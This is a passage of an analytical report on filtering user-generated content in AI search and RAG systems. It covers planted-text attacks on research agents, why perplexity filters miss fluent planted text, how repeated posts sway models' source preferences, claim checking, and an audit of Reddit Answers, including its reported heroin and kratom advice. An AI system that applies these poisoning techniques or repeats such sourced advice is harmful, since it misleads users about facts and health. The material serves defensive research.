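| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Co-STORM didn't search again to replace the missing pages, so it worked from about a fifth fewer sources. Its reports were slightly shorter and scored almost the same.

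The abstract says that dropping user-generated content "degrades the quality of generated reports", but the body of the paper calls the measured changes small. The body describes the data more accurately. A fall of 0.04 on a five-point scale is tiny, and the paper gives no margin of error for it, even though these agents run different searches each time they answer the same question. The abstract's stronger wording seems to rest on the loss of community expertise, which a block removes along with the planted text, but the test didn't measure that loss.

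The measures used by Zhang and colleagues probably would not detect this loss. A language model scored the quality of each report by rating its coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. That score mostly reflects how well the model that wrote the report can organise material, and a capable model can write a well-organised report from almost any set of sources.

The diversity measure converts each source into an embedding and calculates the average difference between them. Removing sources at random wouldn't be expected to lower this average, so the small fall suggests that the blocked pages differed slightly more from the remaining sources than those sources differed from each other. But embeddings mainly capture subject matter, so a company's help page on cancelling a contract and a customer's account of trying to cancel one may have similar embeddings, even if only the customer mentions spending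 an hour on the phone.

The test doesn't show whether blocking makes reports worse. It might be more useful to count the first-hand accounts in each version, or to ask people trying to cancel a contract which version helped them more.

It also covered only one system. OmniThink retrieves about six pages per question, of which one or two are user-generated, and losing them might hurt it more. Outsiders can see the commercial agents' citations, but not how their reports would change if a block removed pages during retrieval.

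### Why a fluency filter keeps the wrong posts

A designer who finds blocking too crude might try to remove only the planted text. One standard method is to discard text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. This can catch some earlier attacks on RAG systems, which used computer-optimised strings of words that often read like gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues tested three measures of fluency on 300 extracts that contained planted text and 300 genuine ones of similar length. The planted text scored as more fluent than the genuine posts on all three. A filter that discards the least fluent text would therefore remove genuine posts before planted ones.

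Reversing the filter, so that it discards the most fluent text, would work only slightly better. On the best of the three measures, a planted extract was more fluent than a genuine one in 67.5% of random pairs, where guessing would give 50%. If the scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads reported in the paper, a filter strict enough to catch 80% of the planted extracts would also discard about half of the genuine ones, starting with the most carefully written.

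Another option is to have a language model check each extract for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated that checking only user-generated pages would increase an agent's model calls by 7–11%, and that checking every page would increase them by 33–61%. They didn't measure how much planted text such a check would catch, which is probably the most important gap in their tests of defences, since the smaller increase seems acceptable. They also considered training a small classifier, but nobody has a suitable set of labelled examples, and the classifier could discard honest posts that happen to recommend a product.

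Checking the finished report didn't work either. Reports containing an invented item were more similar to the clean report on the same question than clean reports on the same topic were to each other. This comparison somewhat favors the attacker, because the clean reports answered different questions and would differ anyway. Even so, planted text is hard to detect in practice because it changes only a small part of a report, and a system in use has no clean version to compare it with.

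### Errors that a blocklist would leave in place

Blocking forums would not have prevented another error that Google discussed in its statement about the glue answer. When people asked how many rocks they should eat, AI Overviews drew on a satirical article that a maker of geological software had republished on its website. Hardly anyone had written seriously about the question, so there was little else to find. Pickr's *Australian sites part of a misinformation effort breaking search* describes a similar problem, in which AI Overviews took from ordinary websites an invented rule that Australian drivers must keep their headlights on at all times.

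Other errors come from how the model uses its sources. Xu and colleagues split their AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages the overview cited. They classed 11.0% as unsupported. For 7.0% of claims, no cited page mentioned the point. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with one another about 1.4%.

The audit measures whether an answer's claims match its sources, not whether they are true. The glue advice would have passed, because the Reddit post did recommend glue. A blocklist doesn't directly improve how well answers match their sources.

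The 11.0% figure is probably too high, because the checking program never opened pages on Reddit, YouTube and similar sites and so could class a claim as unsupported when a post did support it. Xu and colleagues calculated that the rate would fall to about 5.3% if the unread posts supported every claim they might have supported. Even that may be slightly too high, because some cited pages, such as weather forecasts, had changed by the time the program read them.

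The audit counted 9,449 claims that the cited pages either contradicted or failed to mention. Of these, 3,791 were in overviews that cited no user-generated pages. Blocking user-generated sites would not have changed these 3,791 claims, unless the model was using posts without citing them. Using more credible sources might not help much either, since the audit found little relationship between a source's credibility and how faithfully the overview reported it.

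An audit of health answers found worse results, again with little sign that forums were the cause. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Compared with the top five ordinary results, Google's AI overviews relied more on commercial health publishers such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on academic and government sources. The cited page supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. For example, when a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, the overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was on none of the cited pages.

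That estimate is far below the 94.8% of health claims that Xu and colleagues classed as supported. The two audits used different checking programs and very different questions. Xu and colleagues checked only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, while the questions in the other audit averaged 44 words and often described a particular patient's situation. The true rate probably varies a great deal with what people ask.

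Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against criteria that doctors wrote for each question. Where the doctors named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made it. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its statements matched its citations, so it is hard to blame the commercial publishers for the errors, even though the overviews cited them too often. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements, and a reader can't tell whether these came from a blocked site, an approved one or the model's training.

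Conspiracy theories might seem a better case for blocking social media. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, collected Google results about "chemtrails" and the "15-minute city" for a week in January 2026. People who believe in chemtrails think aircraft trails are part of a secret programme to change the weather. The 15-minute city is an urban planning idea that some people believe is a plot to monitor and control residents.

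On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews showed false balance by presenting the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate, even though the evidence strongly favours the other side. For example, the statement in one overview that "critics focus their backlash" on the control aspect implied that the only disagreement was about how much control the plans involve.

In this study, YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the theories appeared in the ordinary list of links. The overviews tended to cite more commercial pages, and one linked to a conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon, which a list of social-media sites wouldn't include. Kasianenko and colleagues put more weight on the wording of the search and the age of the theory. Searching for "15 minute city segregation" produced noticeably different summaries from searching for the plain term. Google had demoted conspiratorial results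 about chemtrails after criticism in 2015, and overviews on that topic rarely mentioned the theory.

Good sources didn't guarantee a good answer on chemtrails either. *How Google Search and AI Overviews Respond to Query Variations* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a conference talk on an earlier stage of the same project. The ordinary search results were mostly authoritative, but the overviews usually didn't explicitly contradict the theory. The later study found that they generally did, though they often just called it misinformation without explaining why it was wrong.

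Social-media posts were more clearly at fault in *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact. The charity searched Google with images from misleading videos, and in four examples the overviews repeated false claims made about those videos on social media. Google blamed the image search, which had found posts and other web pages that showed the same image with a false story. A blocklist would have removed the posts but not the other pages.

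## Discounting by tone, by source and by claim

Designers who want a more selective method than a blocklist can filter a passage by how it is written, weight it by who published it, or check what it claims.

### Filtering by tone

A tone filter relies on subjectivity classification, in which a program labels each sentence as either the author's own view or a factual report. The filter drops passages labeled subjective or gives them less weight. The rationale is that opinionated language often accompanies claims that are misleading or impossible to verify.

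The CheckThat! lab, a yearly contest for fact-checking software, has compared many of these classifiers. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity* (Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 20 teams classified sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. As in the PolitiFact tests, the score is macro-F1, here calculated over these two classes.

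| Language | Best macro-F1 | Agreement between human annotators | Training sentences in that language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.85 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Romanian | 0.81 | 0.30 | No |
| Italian | 0.81 | 0.53 | Yes |
| English | 0.81 | 0.43 | Yes |
| Polish | 0.69 | One annotator | No |
| Arabic | 0.69 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Ukrainian | 0.64 | One annotator | No |
| Greek | 0.51 | 0.36 | No |

The Greek result is very weak. Of the 284 Greek test sentences, 236 were objective, so a program that answered "objective" every time would have scored about 0.45. A lack of training data explains only part of the pattern, since Romanian also had none and did as well as English. *XplaiNLP at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) points out that languages also mark opinion differently, through verb forms, word order or style.

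The agreement figures run from 0, for agreement no better than chance, to 1, for complete agreement. The organisers used different statistics for different languages, so the figures are only roughly comparable. None is high, so people often disagree about whether a sentence is subjective. The German annotators agreed less than the year before and had to discuss every disputed sentence.

The published examples show why this is hard. A Ukrainian sentence quoting Donald Trump as saying that Europe has a big immigration problem is labelled "objective", presumably because the opinion is Trump's and not the journalist's. Another, reporting that a vice-chancellor thinks European regulation is failing at its task, is labelled "subjective". A Bulgarian sentence meaning "I felt stupil when I found out the facts" is labelled "objective", although it describes a feeling. Two filters described as removing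 subjective text could therefore remove quite different posts. A filter built on these labels might keep many first-hand accounts that one built on a broader definition of subjectivity would drop.

The difficulty comes partly from judging sentences one at a time. *AI Wizards at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) notes that the classifier isn't given the rest of the article, which a reader might need to recognise irony. Forum posts are probably harder to judge this way than news. The Reddit joke about putting glue on pizza reads as plain advice, so a tone filter would probably have let it through.

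Many texts also mix fact and opinion. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) rates texts on a scale from 0 to 100, with mixed texts in between, instead of labelling them subjective or objective. Its instructions to GPT-5 add that a subjective text need not be emotional. The scale describes mixed texts better, but human annotators' scores still varied, and a designer who wants to delete passages must choose a cut-off.

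The contest's most recent scores on this problem are from 2025. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks for 2026, none of which concerns subjectivity.

### What a good tone classifier would remove

Even a good subjectivity classifier makes a poor misinformation filter, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a search returns 1,000 passages, 300 subjective and 700 objective, and that 10% of the subjective passages and 5% of the objective ones are misleading. The filter removes every passage the classifier flags, which includes 80% of the subjective passages and, by mistake, 10% of the objective ones.

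| | Passages | Misleading | Removed | Misleading and removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | 300 | 30 | 240 | 24 |
| Objective | 700 | 35 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 65 | 310 | 27.5 |

The filter removes 310 passages, about 28 of them misleading, and misses about 37 other misleading passages. It discards roughly ten sound passages for each misleading one. Removing 310 passages at random would catch about 20 misleading ones, so filtering by tone catches only seven or eight more. The share of misleading passages falls from 6.5% to 5.4%.

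The invented classifier would have a macro-F1 of about 0.85, level with the best German system. Even a perfect classifier would hardly help, because more than half of the misleading passages in the example are objective in tone. It would remove all 300 subjective passages and still leave the 35 misleading objective ones, which would make up 5% of the remaining text.

The result depends on the assumed rates. If half of the subjective passages were misleading, the filter would look much better. These rates will differ between a forum about supplements and one about photography, so a designer would need to measure them for the corpus being filtered before using tone as a proxy for falsehood.

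A classifier can also inform readers without deleting anything. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that highlights the subjective sentences in an article and shows their percentage on a gauge. A slider lets users set how confident the classifier must be before it marks a sentence. A RAG system could attach similar labels to the passages it gives the model, to guard against the error seen in RAGuard, where opinion is mistaken for fact. A wrong label would do less damage than a wrong deletion because the passage would still be available.

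### Weighting by source

Credibility weighting uses the publisher instead of the wording. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* does this by multiplying two numbers:

score = similarity to the question × weight of the source type

The weights in its health corpus are 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for user-generated posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The method reorders the same documents and passes the top five to the model.

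These weights can have nearly the same effect as a block. A forum post that matched the question perfectly, with a similarity of 1, would score 0.40, and a government page would outrank it with any similarity above about 0.44. Five loosely relevant official pages would be enough to push the post out of the results. If there are no such pages, the post can still be retrieved, which a blocklist wouldn't allow.

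The paper tested the formula on 120 documents and ten questions. Ten of the documents were false, written to resemble the questions and marked as user-generated or AI-generated. Weighting raised the share of relevant documents in the top five results from 48% to 72%, but lowered the share of false documents only from 32% to 28%, or from 16 to 14 of the 50 results across all ten questions. Results improved for four questions, stayed the same for four and got worse for two.

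A likely reason is that every user-generated post has the same weight, so the formula doesn't change the order among them. A false post that closely matches the question still ranks above an honest post that matches it less well. The paper suggests that in the two questions that got worse, the weighting replaced honest documents of low standing with false ones. With only ten questions, the small overall change could easily be chance. The test also somewhat favoured the method, because the false documents were labelled accurately. The weighting would have helped a false document labelled as a government page.

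The designers guessed the weights. The paper describes a test that adjusted them after each question, using simulated feedback on whether the results were good. The weight for government pages rose to nearly 1, while the weight for user-generated posts stayed at exactly 0.40, because the method updates a source type's weight only when that type appears in the top five results. A source type that starts with a low weight may therefore never have it raised, even if its content is useful.

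### The source preferences that models already have

A system may discount forum users even if its designer sets no weights, because language models do this on their own. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) measured the effect in 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

They used fictional people, buildings, products and other entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory. Each test showed a model two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and asked which value was right. Both values were equally plausible. Schuster and colleagues first showed the tables without sources, then attributed each to an invented one: a government agency, a newspaper, a named private person or a social-media user with a handle such as @GrantedMortal7505. Their measure of source preference is the change in the model's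 answer:

source preference = P(A | sources shown) − P(A | no sources shown)

P(A) is the probability that the model chooses the value in table A. Suppose it is 50% without sources and rises to 65% when table A comes from a civil registry and table B from a social-media user. The model's preference for the registry is then 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes any tendency to choose that value regardless of source, and showing the tables in both orders controls for many models' bias towards whichever comes first. "Preference" here means only a shift in probability and needn't imply that the model holds an opinion about anyone.

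Overall, the models ranked government sources first, then newspapers, then private persons and social-media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models gave more weight to a table with a source than to one without, even when the source was an unknown username. They also favoured accounts with more followers, even though followers can be bought.

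The models had no way to tell which of the two equally plausible values was right, so the best answer was arguably that the question couldn't be settled. When Schuster and colleagues offered that option, most models seldom chose it. Preferring institutions is a reasonable default for a date of birth, which a civil registry should have on record, but it would be a poor one for how long a carrier's customers wait on the phone. Schuster and colleagues say that no "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" exists, and their tests contained no questions of opinion or taste.

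Newer models show something similar in live web searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, requests for products, hotels and academic papers. Each model searched the web and chose which of up to ten results to show the user. Song and colleagues then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating the list so that each result appeared once in every position.

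All 12 models selected Reddit pages less often than comparable results from an average source, by 13 to 37 percentage points in searches for products, 24 to 51 for hotels and 21 to 38 for papers. YouTube was also selected less often, as were Facebook and Instagram in the searches for products and hotels.

Much of this gap may be reasonable. A Reddit thread can mention a suitable kettle without selling it, or discuss a paper without reproducing it. Song and colleagues matched results on the stated requirements, which wouldn't capture that difference. They also hid web addresses and source names from the models to measure the effect of the name alone. Restoring the names lowered the scores of disfavoured sources by an average of 5.9 points. That average covers many sites, but it is far smaller than Reddit's deficit, which suggests that most of the deficit comes from the pages' content.

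The source's name still affects which text a model chooses. When Song and colleagues swapped the source labels on pairs of results and left the text alone, models chose the same text more often under a favoured name, by 2.5 to 64.7 points depending on the model and the kind of search. The label mattered less once they added a price that the product descriptions had lacked. Models seem to use the source partly to fill in what a text leaves out. If so, a forum's name would matter more when a search engine returns a short extract than when it returns the full thread.

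A model can discount even a reputable organisation when it sees the organisation's social-media handle instead of its name. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-Nano, a small model from 2025, preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other outlets 80% of the time when given its name, but only 53% when given its X handle, apparently because the model failed to connect the two. The paper also reports that telling models to ignore the source was largely ineffective.

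A forum post can therefore be discounted twice, first when a re-ranker multiplies its score by 0.40 and again when the model gives it less weight because of the username beside it. The designer chose only the first discount, so it would be wise to measure the second before setting the re-ranker's weights.

### How repetition reverses the order

Repetition easily overcomes the models' tendency to discount social media. Schuster and colleagues paired a table from a government source with a conflicting table from social media, then added a second copy of the social-media table from the same account. The copy added no evidence, but it moved the average result by about 30 percentage points, and every model then favoured the social-media value.

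They also separated repetition from real agreement. When two accounts each had their own copy of the table, the result moved by about 34 points. When a single table listed both accounts as its sources, the result moved by only about 6 points and the models still favored the government source. The amount of evidence is the same in both cases, so the models were responding almost entirely to seeing the text twice.

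A marketer can exploit this weakness by pasting one claim into several threads. Removing duplicates before the model reads the results would catch exact copies, but reworded ones are harder to catch. Schuster and colleagues also tried instructing the model to weigh the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

Their training method worked better. They began with two copies of a model and kept one, the teacher, unchanged. The teacher answered a question with no repeated table, and its probabilities became the target. The other copy, the student, answered the same question twice, once without repetition and once with a table repeated. Training adjusted the student to reduce this quantity:

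loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term keeps the student's ordinary source preferences from drifting, and the second trains it to answer as though the extra copy weren't there.

Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, with newspapers and private individuals as sources, then tested it on government and social-media sources that weren't in the training data. They combined the training with a prompt about credibility. When repeated text with no source contradicted a government source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the repeated text contradicted a social-media source, the effect fell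 from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for government rose from 3.4 points to 9.1. Before training, one repetition had affected this model about ten times as much as the difference between a government agency and an anonymous account.

The method makes a model more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. If ten buyers independently report the same fault in a kettle, a good system should give their reports more weight than a single complaint. A model that has learned to disregard repeated text may also disregard those buyers. The trained model did treat two separate accounts more like the single table that named them both, and the untrained models had given that table little extra weight. To distinguish ten independent reports from one report quoted ten times, a system needs to know where each post came from, and neither the formula nor the training provides that information.

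### Checking each claim

A claim checker turns a passage's assertion into a search query, retrieves evidence, and asks a model whether the evidence supports or contradicts the assertion. It can then block the claim or let it pass. In principle, a checker could keep an accurate sentence in a forum post and reject a false one next to it.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, tested such a checker on requests to write news articles. They collected 440 false claims from eight regions, including Nigeria, Nepal and the United States, and translated each into eight languages. They did the same with 400 true claims from similar sources, which makes the study unusually informative, because a checker that rejected everything would score perfectly on the false claims. For each request, the system retrieved five web documents, excluding sites on a list of unreliable sources.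 A model labelled the claim factual or non-factual, and only claims labelled factual went on to the writing stage.

Checking reduced the number of false articles by up to 53%, but it also stopped many true ones. The writing model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote nearly all the true articles requested without the checker and significantly fewer with it. Khan, Dogan and colleagues call this "over-skepticism" and chart the errors for each pairing of language and region instead of giving a single rate. The share of true claims wrongly stopped varied more with the language of the request than with the region it concerned.

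The checker usually did best when it searched in the language of the region, such as Nepali for claims about Nepal. It did worse on combinations such as Turkish requests about Cameroon. Igbo was an exception, with low accuracy even for Nigerian claims, probably because there is less Igbo text on the web to find. Claims about the United States were the easiest. People who write about places with little online coverage are therefore more likely to have a true statement rejected. (Text filters can also remove posts in minority dialects, for reasons unconnected with evidence.)

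The decision rule is probably part of the problem. The model was instructed to answer "factual" if the documents supported the claim and "non-factual" if they contradicted it, with no third option if they did neither. It seems to have treated missing evidence as a reason to reject. A checker with an "unverified" label could pass such a claim on with a warning, although the answering model would then have to decide what to do with it.

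The ratio of true to false claims also matters. Khan, Dogan and colleagues tested roughly equal numbers of each, but in most collections sound passages far outnumber misleading ones. In the invented set of 1,000 passages, 65 were misleading and 935 weren't. Suppose a checker could assess all of them and stopped half of the misleading ones. If it also wrongly stopped 10% of the sound passages, it would discard about 94 of them to catch about 32 misleading ones. The tone filter did much worse, discarding about 282 to catch 28. If the checker wrongly stopped 30% of the sound passages, it would discard about 280 and lose most of its advantage over the tone filter.

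Some claims are hard to check even with good evidence. Struß and colleagues note that numerical claims are still harder for language models to verify than other claims. A parcel rate is a numerical claim, and it also applies only to a particular date. Their 2026 contest tries to improve verification by having a model reason about each claim many times. A second program then ranks the attempts and takes the verdict from the best ones. In another of their tasks, software has to find the scientific study that a social-media post mentions without linking to it, as in "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work". A system could then compare the post with its source, which is useful for false claims that nobody has yet refuted.

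Claim checkers do worst on first-hand reports. If a seller writes that a carrier charged them a new fee last week, there may be no other page about it, and a checker that requires confirmation will reject the report because it is new. Checking claims against a closed collection of vetted articles would make this worse because, as Einarsson and colleagues point out, a curated corpus can't cover every question.

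### Where each filter fails

The invented texts about parcel rates show how the three filters differ. The table assumes that each one works as its designers intend.

| Text | Tone filter | Source weighting | Claim check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seller accurately reports on a forum what the carrier charged last week | May drop it, depending on the definition of "subjective" | Marks it down | May reject it for lack of confirmation |
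| A seller posts last year's rate as the current one | Keeps it | Marks it down | Catches it if the evidence is up to date |
| A newspaper columnist complains that the rates are unfair | Drops it | Keeps it fairly high | Has nothing to check |
| An official-looking help page gives the wrong rate | Keeps it | Ranks it near the top | Catches it if the search finds the real schedule |
| An employee of the carrier poses as a happy customer | Drops it, along with honest praise | Marks it down, along with honest praise | Has no record to check it against |

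Only the claim check can distinguish the seller with the right rate from the one with the wrong rate, and only if suitable evidence exists. Source weighting treats both sellers alike. It also gives extra weight to the faulty help page, which is the more dangerous error because readers have less reason to doubt that page.

The filters could work better together if the tone classifier chose which sentences to check instead of which to delete. Opinions would go through labeled as opinions, and factual statements would go to the checker. This would keep the columnist's complaint and still catch last year's rate. It would work less well on sentences that contain both, such as a complaint that the rates are unfair "because they doubled the price". If the classifier passed the whole sentence as opinion, the price claim would go through unchecked.

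Even combined, discounting by tone, by source and by claim would not expose an employee who poses as a customer. The post sounds like a customer's, it appears on the same forum that honest customers use, and no public record shows whether the writer was pleased with a delivery. A moderator who can see that the account has praised the same carrier in forty threads has a better chance, but that evidence is in the account's history rather than in the post.

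## What Reddit's own AI search keeps and drops

An AI search system can lose viewpoints even if it doesn't block or discount forums. Reddit Answers, which Reddit launched in December 2024, retrieves posts and comments from across the site and writes an answer in sections, with short quotations that link to the original comments. Its sources don't include official pages or newspapers, so any loss of viewpoints must come from how it selects and rewrites the posts and comments.

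Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited Reddit Answers in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*. They asked it 10,000 questions three times each and downloaded the full threads behind the answers, 14.68 million comments in all. They could therefore see what the system had left out, which outsiders usually can't do with Google or ChatGPT.

### How the audit worked

The questions came from 20 subreddits where people seek advice or support on topics like money, health, law, parenting and computer problems. The ten larger ones had a median of 3.5 million subscribers, and the ten smaller ones had a median of 210,000.

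Goyal and colleagues collected posts from August 2025 to July 2026 and had GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite each one as a short query, because Reddit Answers refused about three-quarters of the posts they pasted in whole. The queries include one about the best high-yield savings account, which has a nearly factual answer, and "How long was your longest health anxiety flare-up?", which only people who have had one can answer.

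They ran the whole set three times, about five hours apart, so new posts or votes on Reddit probably did not cause much of the difference between runs.

### Retrieval decides most of the answer

When Reddit Answers retrieved the same posts in two runs, it usually wrote nearly the same answer. For questions from the large communities, 89.6% of these pairs of answers had almost identical text. When the retrieved posts differed, only one pair in 8,657 had almost identical text. Nearly all the variation between runs therefore comes from the search rather than from the writing model.

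The search itself varied a lot between runs. Two runs retrieved exactly the same posts in 41.8% of cases for questions from large communities and 24.6% for small ones. Goyal and colleagues also measured the overlap between runs, defined as the number of posts in both runs divided by the number in either. The median was 0.60 for large communities and 0.43 for small ones. If each run retrieved eight posts, about six would be the same for a large community and about five for a small one. A view that depends on one thread can therefore appear in an answer on one run and be missing on the next.

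The answers changed less than their sources. The median embedding similarity between two answers to the same question was about 0.9, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.33 for answers to different questions from the same community. Perhaps different threads tend to give the same advice, so little is lost when one replaces another. But two answers could have similar embeddings even if only one of them warns about a fee.

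A typical answer drew on about seven communities, and only about one post in six came from the community where the question started. Roughly two-thirds of the posts retrieved for questions from small communities came from larger ones, while 61.8% of those retrieved for questions from large communities came from smaller ones. A search that gave little weight to community size would produce much the same pattern, because most other communities are smaller than a very large one.

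The wording of the queries probably explains some of it too. Goyal and colleagues told the rewriting model to remove nationality and other personal details unless they were central to the question. Five of the ten small communities are national forums, such as r/PersonalFinanceNZ for New Zealand and r/auslegal for Australian law. One query from the New Zealand forum asks how long people are fixing their mortgage rates, and one from the Australian forum asks where to learn about "my country's law". Neither names the country, so Reddit Answers had little information about which country's forums to search. Real users might well have typed "NZ", so the audit may overstate how often such questions get answers from elsewhere. When they do, a user in New Zealand can receive advice that is only correct for the United States.

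Goyal and colleagues also checked whether the search found the post each query came from. It did for 35.7% of the queries from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones, and it found posts with high scores more often. For 79.3% of a sample of 589 queries, no retrieved post matched the query more closely than the original post. They take this as evidence that the system doesn't retrieve posts from other communities simply because they match better. The comparison is biased toward the original post, though, because the model wrote the query from it. Missing that post also matters little if other posts raise the same question.

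### Which comments get selected

Goyal and colleagues next compared the comments that an answer quoted or listed as sources with other comments in the same threads. They report the differences as odds ratios. The odds of selection are the chance that a comment is selected divided by the chance that it isn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

An odds ratio is the number by which a feature multiplies a comment's odds of selection. Suppose a comment has a 2% chance of selection, or odds of about 0.020. A feature with an odds ratio of 2.88 raises the odds to about 0.059, which is a 5.6% chance. A ratio below 1 reduces the chance, so a ratio of 0.79 would lower it from 2% to 1.6%.

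In the table, an asterisk marks ratios for an increase of one standard deviation, a typical difference between comments. For scores, one standard deviation is about 29 places in a thread of 100 comments, if the scores are evenly spread. The last column compares only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post.

| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio, all comments | Odds ratio, top-level only |
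|---|---|---|
| Higher score than others in the thread* | 2.88 | 2.86 |
| Contains an external link | 2.25 | 1.59 |
| Top-level | 1.97 | Not applicable |
| Longer* | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| More formal* | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| More directive ("should", "must")* | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| More experiential* | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Flagged by Reddit as controversial | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Posted later* | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Deeper in a chain of replies* | 0.50 | Not applicable |

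A comment's score has the largest effect on whether it is selected. The median selected comment was at the 91st percentile of its thread by score, compared with the 45th for the median unselected comment. Assuming scores are evenly spread, that gap alone would multiply the odds of selection about fivefold. Selected comments were also posted earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the rest. About 92% of selected comments were top-level, compared with 53% of all comments.

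A comment counts as "experiential" here if it uses many personal pronouns, past-tense verbs and words for feeling or perceiving. Such comments were somewhat less likely to be selected, partly because Reddit's voters gave them lower scores. Scores, position and timing account for about 37% of the association, and the rest remains when Goyal and colleagues compare equally visible comments.

Another possible explanation is that the selected comments answer the question better. Direct answers tend to get votes, and a search tool should select them. Comparing only top-level comments helps test this explanation, because deep replies often just thank someone or continue an argument. In that comparison, the ratios for score, length and timing barely change. The associations with links, formality and experiential language weaken but keep their direction, and the penalty for controversial comments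 grows. Goyal and colleagues also estimated how strong a hidden factor, such as directness, would have to be to explain the remaining associations. It would need to be about six times as strong as the visibility measures they included for experiential language, and 2.7 times as strong for formality. They give no such estimate for score, where directness seems most likely to matter.

### Unpopular, wrong or late

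Reddit starts each comment at one point, so a score of zero or below means downvotes have outnumbered other readers' upvotes. Such comments made up 5.1% of everything Goyal and colleagues downloaded but only 0.53% of the comments Reddit Answers selected. They conclude that minority and contrarian positions become less visible before the model starts writing its answer.

The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the audit didn't check whether any comment was true. A misinformation filter should drop a downvoted comment that tells someone to ignore chest pain. Readers also downvote comments for being rude or off topic, or only because they disagree. The comments downvoted only over disagreement are the ones that matter for viewpoint diversity, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the rest.

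The tenfold gap also affects few of the selected comments. If Reddit Answers had selected comments regardless of score, about 51 in every 1,000 would have been unpopular, instead of about five, a change of fewer than one comment in twenty. Nearly 95% of all comments had a positive score, so most of those that the system passed over must have had positive scores too. Readers hadn't rejected these comments, but many had probably reached few people.

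A comment's timing affects its votes as well as its exposure. Goyal and colleagues cite experiments in which earlier ratings changed later ones, so a comment that gets a few early points tends to collect more. In a hypothetical thread about cancelling a cable contract, the first reply advises asking for the retention department, which will waive the exit fee, and it gets 400 points in a day. A week later another customer writes that the company has stopped doing this, and gets one point because everyone has left. Selecting comments by score would drop this dissenting comment, even though it corrects the first reply.

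Popular discussions don't necessarily get more checking. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (2026) studied discussions of AI agents in two Reddit communities, using fixed rules about wording to find the first sign that someone was verifying a claim. In highly visible threads, that sign appeared later than in obscure ones, or not at all. The study covers one subject and compares whole threads, so it doesn't show whether the top comment in a thread is more or less accurate than the others.

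Moderators could supply some of the missing checks, but their official comments almost never reach an answer. The odds ratio for appearing in an answer is 0.01 for comments marked as official and 0.05 for pinned ones. Many of these are routine reminders about a forum's rules, so it is sensible to leave them out. But if a moderator pinned a warning that a popular remedy is dangerous, the system would probably drop that too.

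Votes don't filter out abuse very well either. Toxic comments scored slightly higher in their threads than other comments. Reddit Answers corrected for this slightly, as it was less likely to select a toxic comment than an equally visible non-toxic one.

Reddit's AI search has included dangerous advice in its answers. In October 2025, 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that Reddit's app was showing AI answers beside a discussion in a family-medicine forum. One answer recommended treating pain with kratom, a herbal extract that the US Food and Drug Administration warns people not to use. A health worker quoted in Slashdot's *Reddit Mod Warns 'Do Not Trust' AI-Powered 'Reddit Answers'* found that the first post cited in that answer urged people to stop their prescribed medication and take high doses of kratom. KnowTechie reported that another answer highlighted a comment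 that read "Heroin, ironically, has saved my life in those instances".

After Reddit Answers suggested heroin for pain, Reddit stopped showing the feature's answers on sensitive topics beside conversations, Engadget reported in *Moderators call for AI controls after Reddit Answers suggests heroin for pain*. The feature already excluded private, quarantined and adult communities and some mature topics. Moderators had asked for a way to turn it off or flag bad answers, which would have let people who know the subject decide. Filtering by topic is cruder because it hides a patient's careful account of living with pain along with the comment about heroin.

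Whether this amounts to erasure also depends on the unit of counting. Goyal and colleagues counted comments, but if ten people make the same point, an answer can omit nine of their comments without losing a view. Measuring perspective coverage, the share of distinct positions that reach the answer, would require labeling the positions in a sample of threads. If experts then judged the factual claims among those positions, researchers could count how many sound minority views and how many errors the answers omitted.

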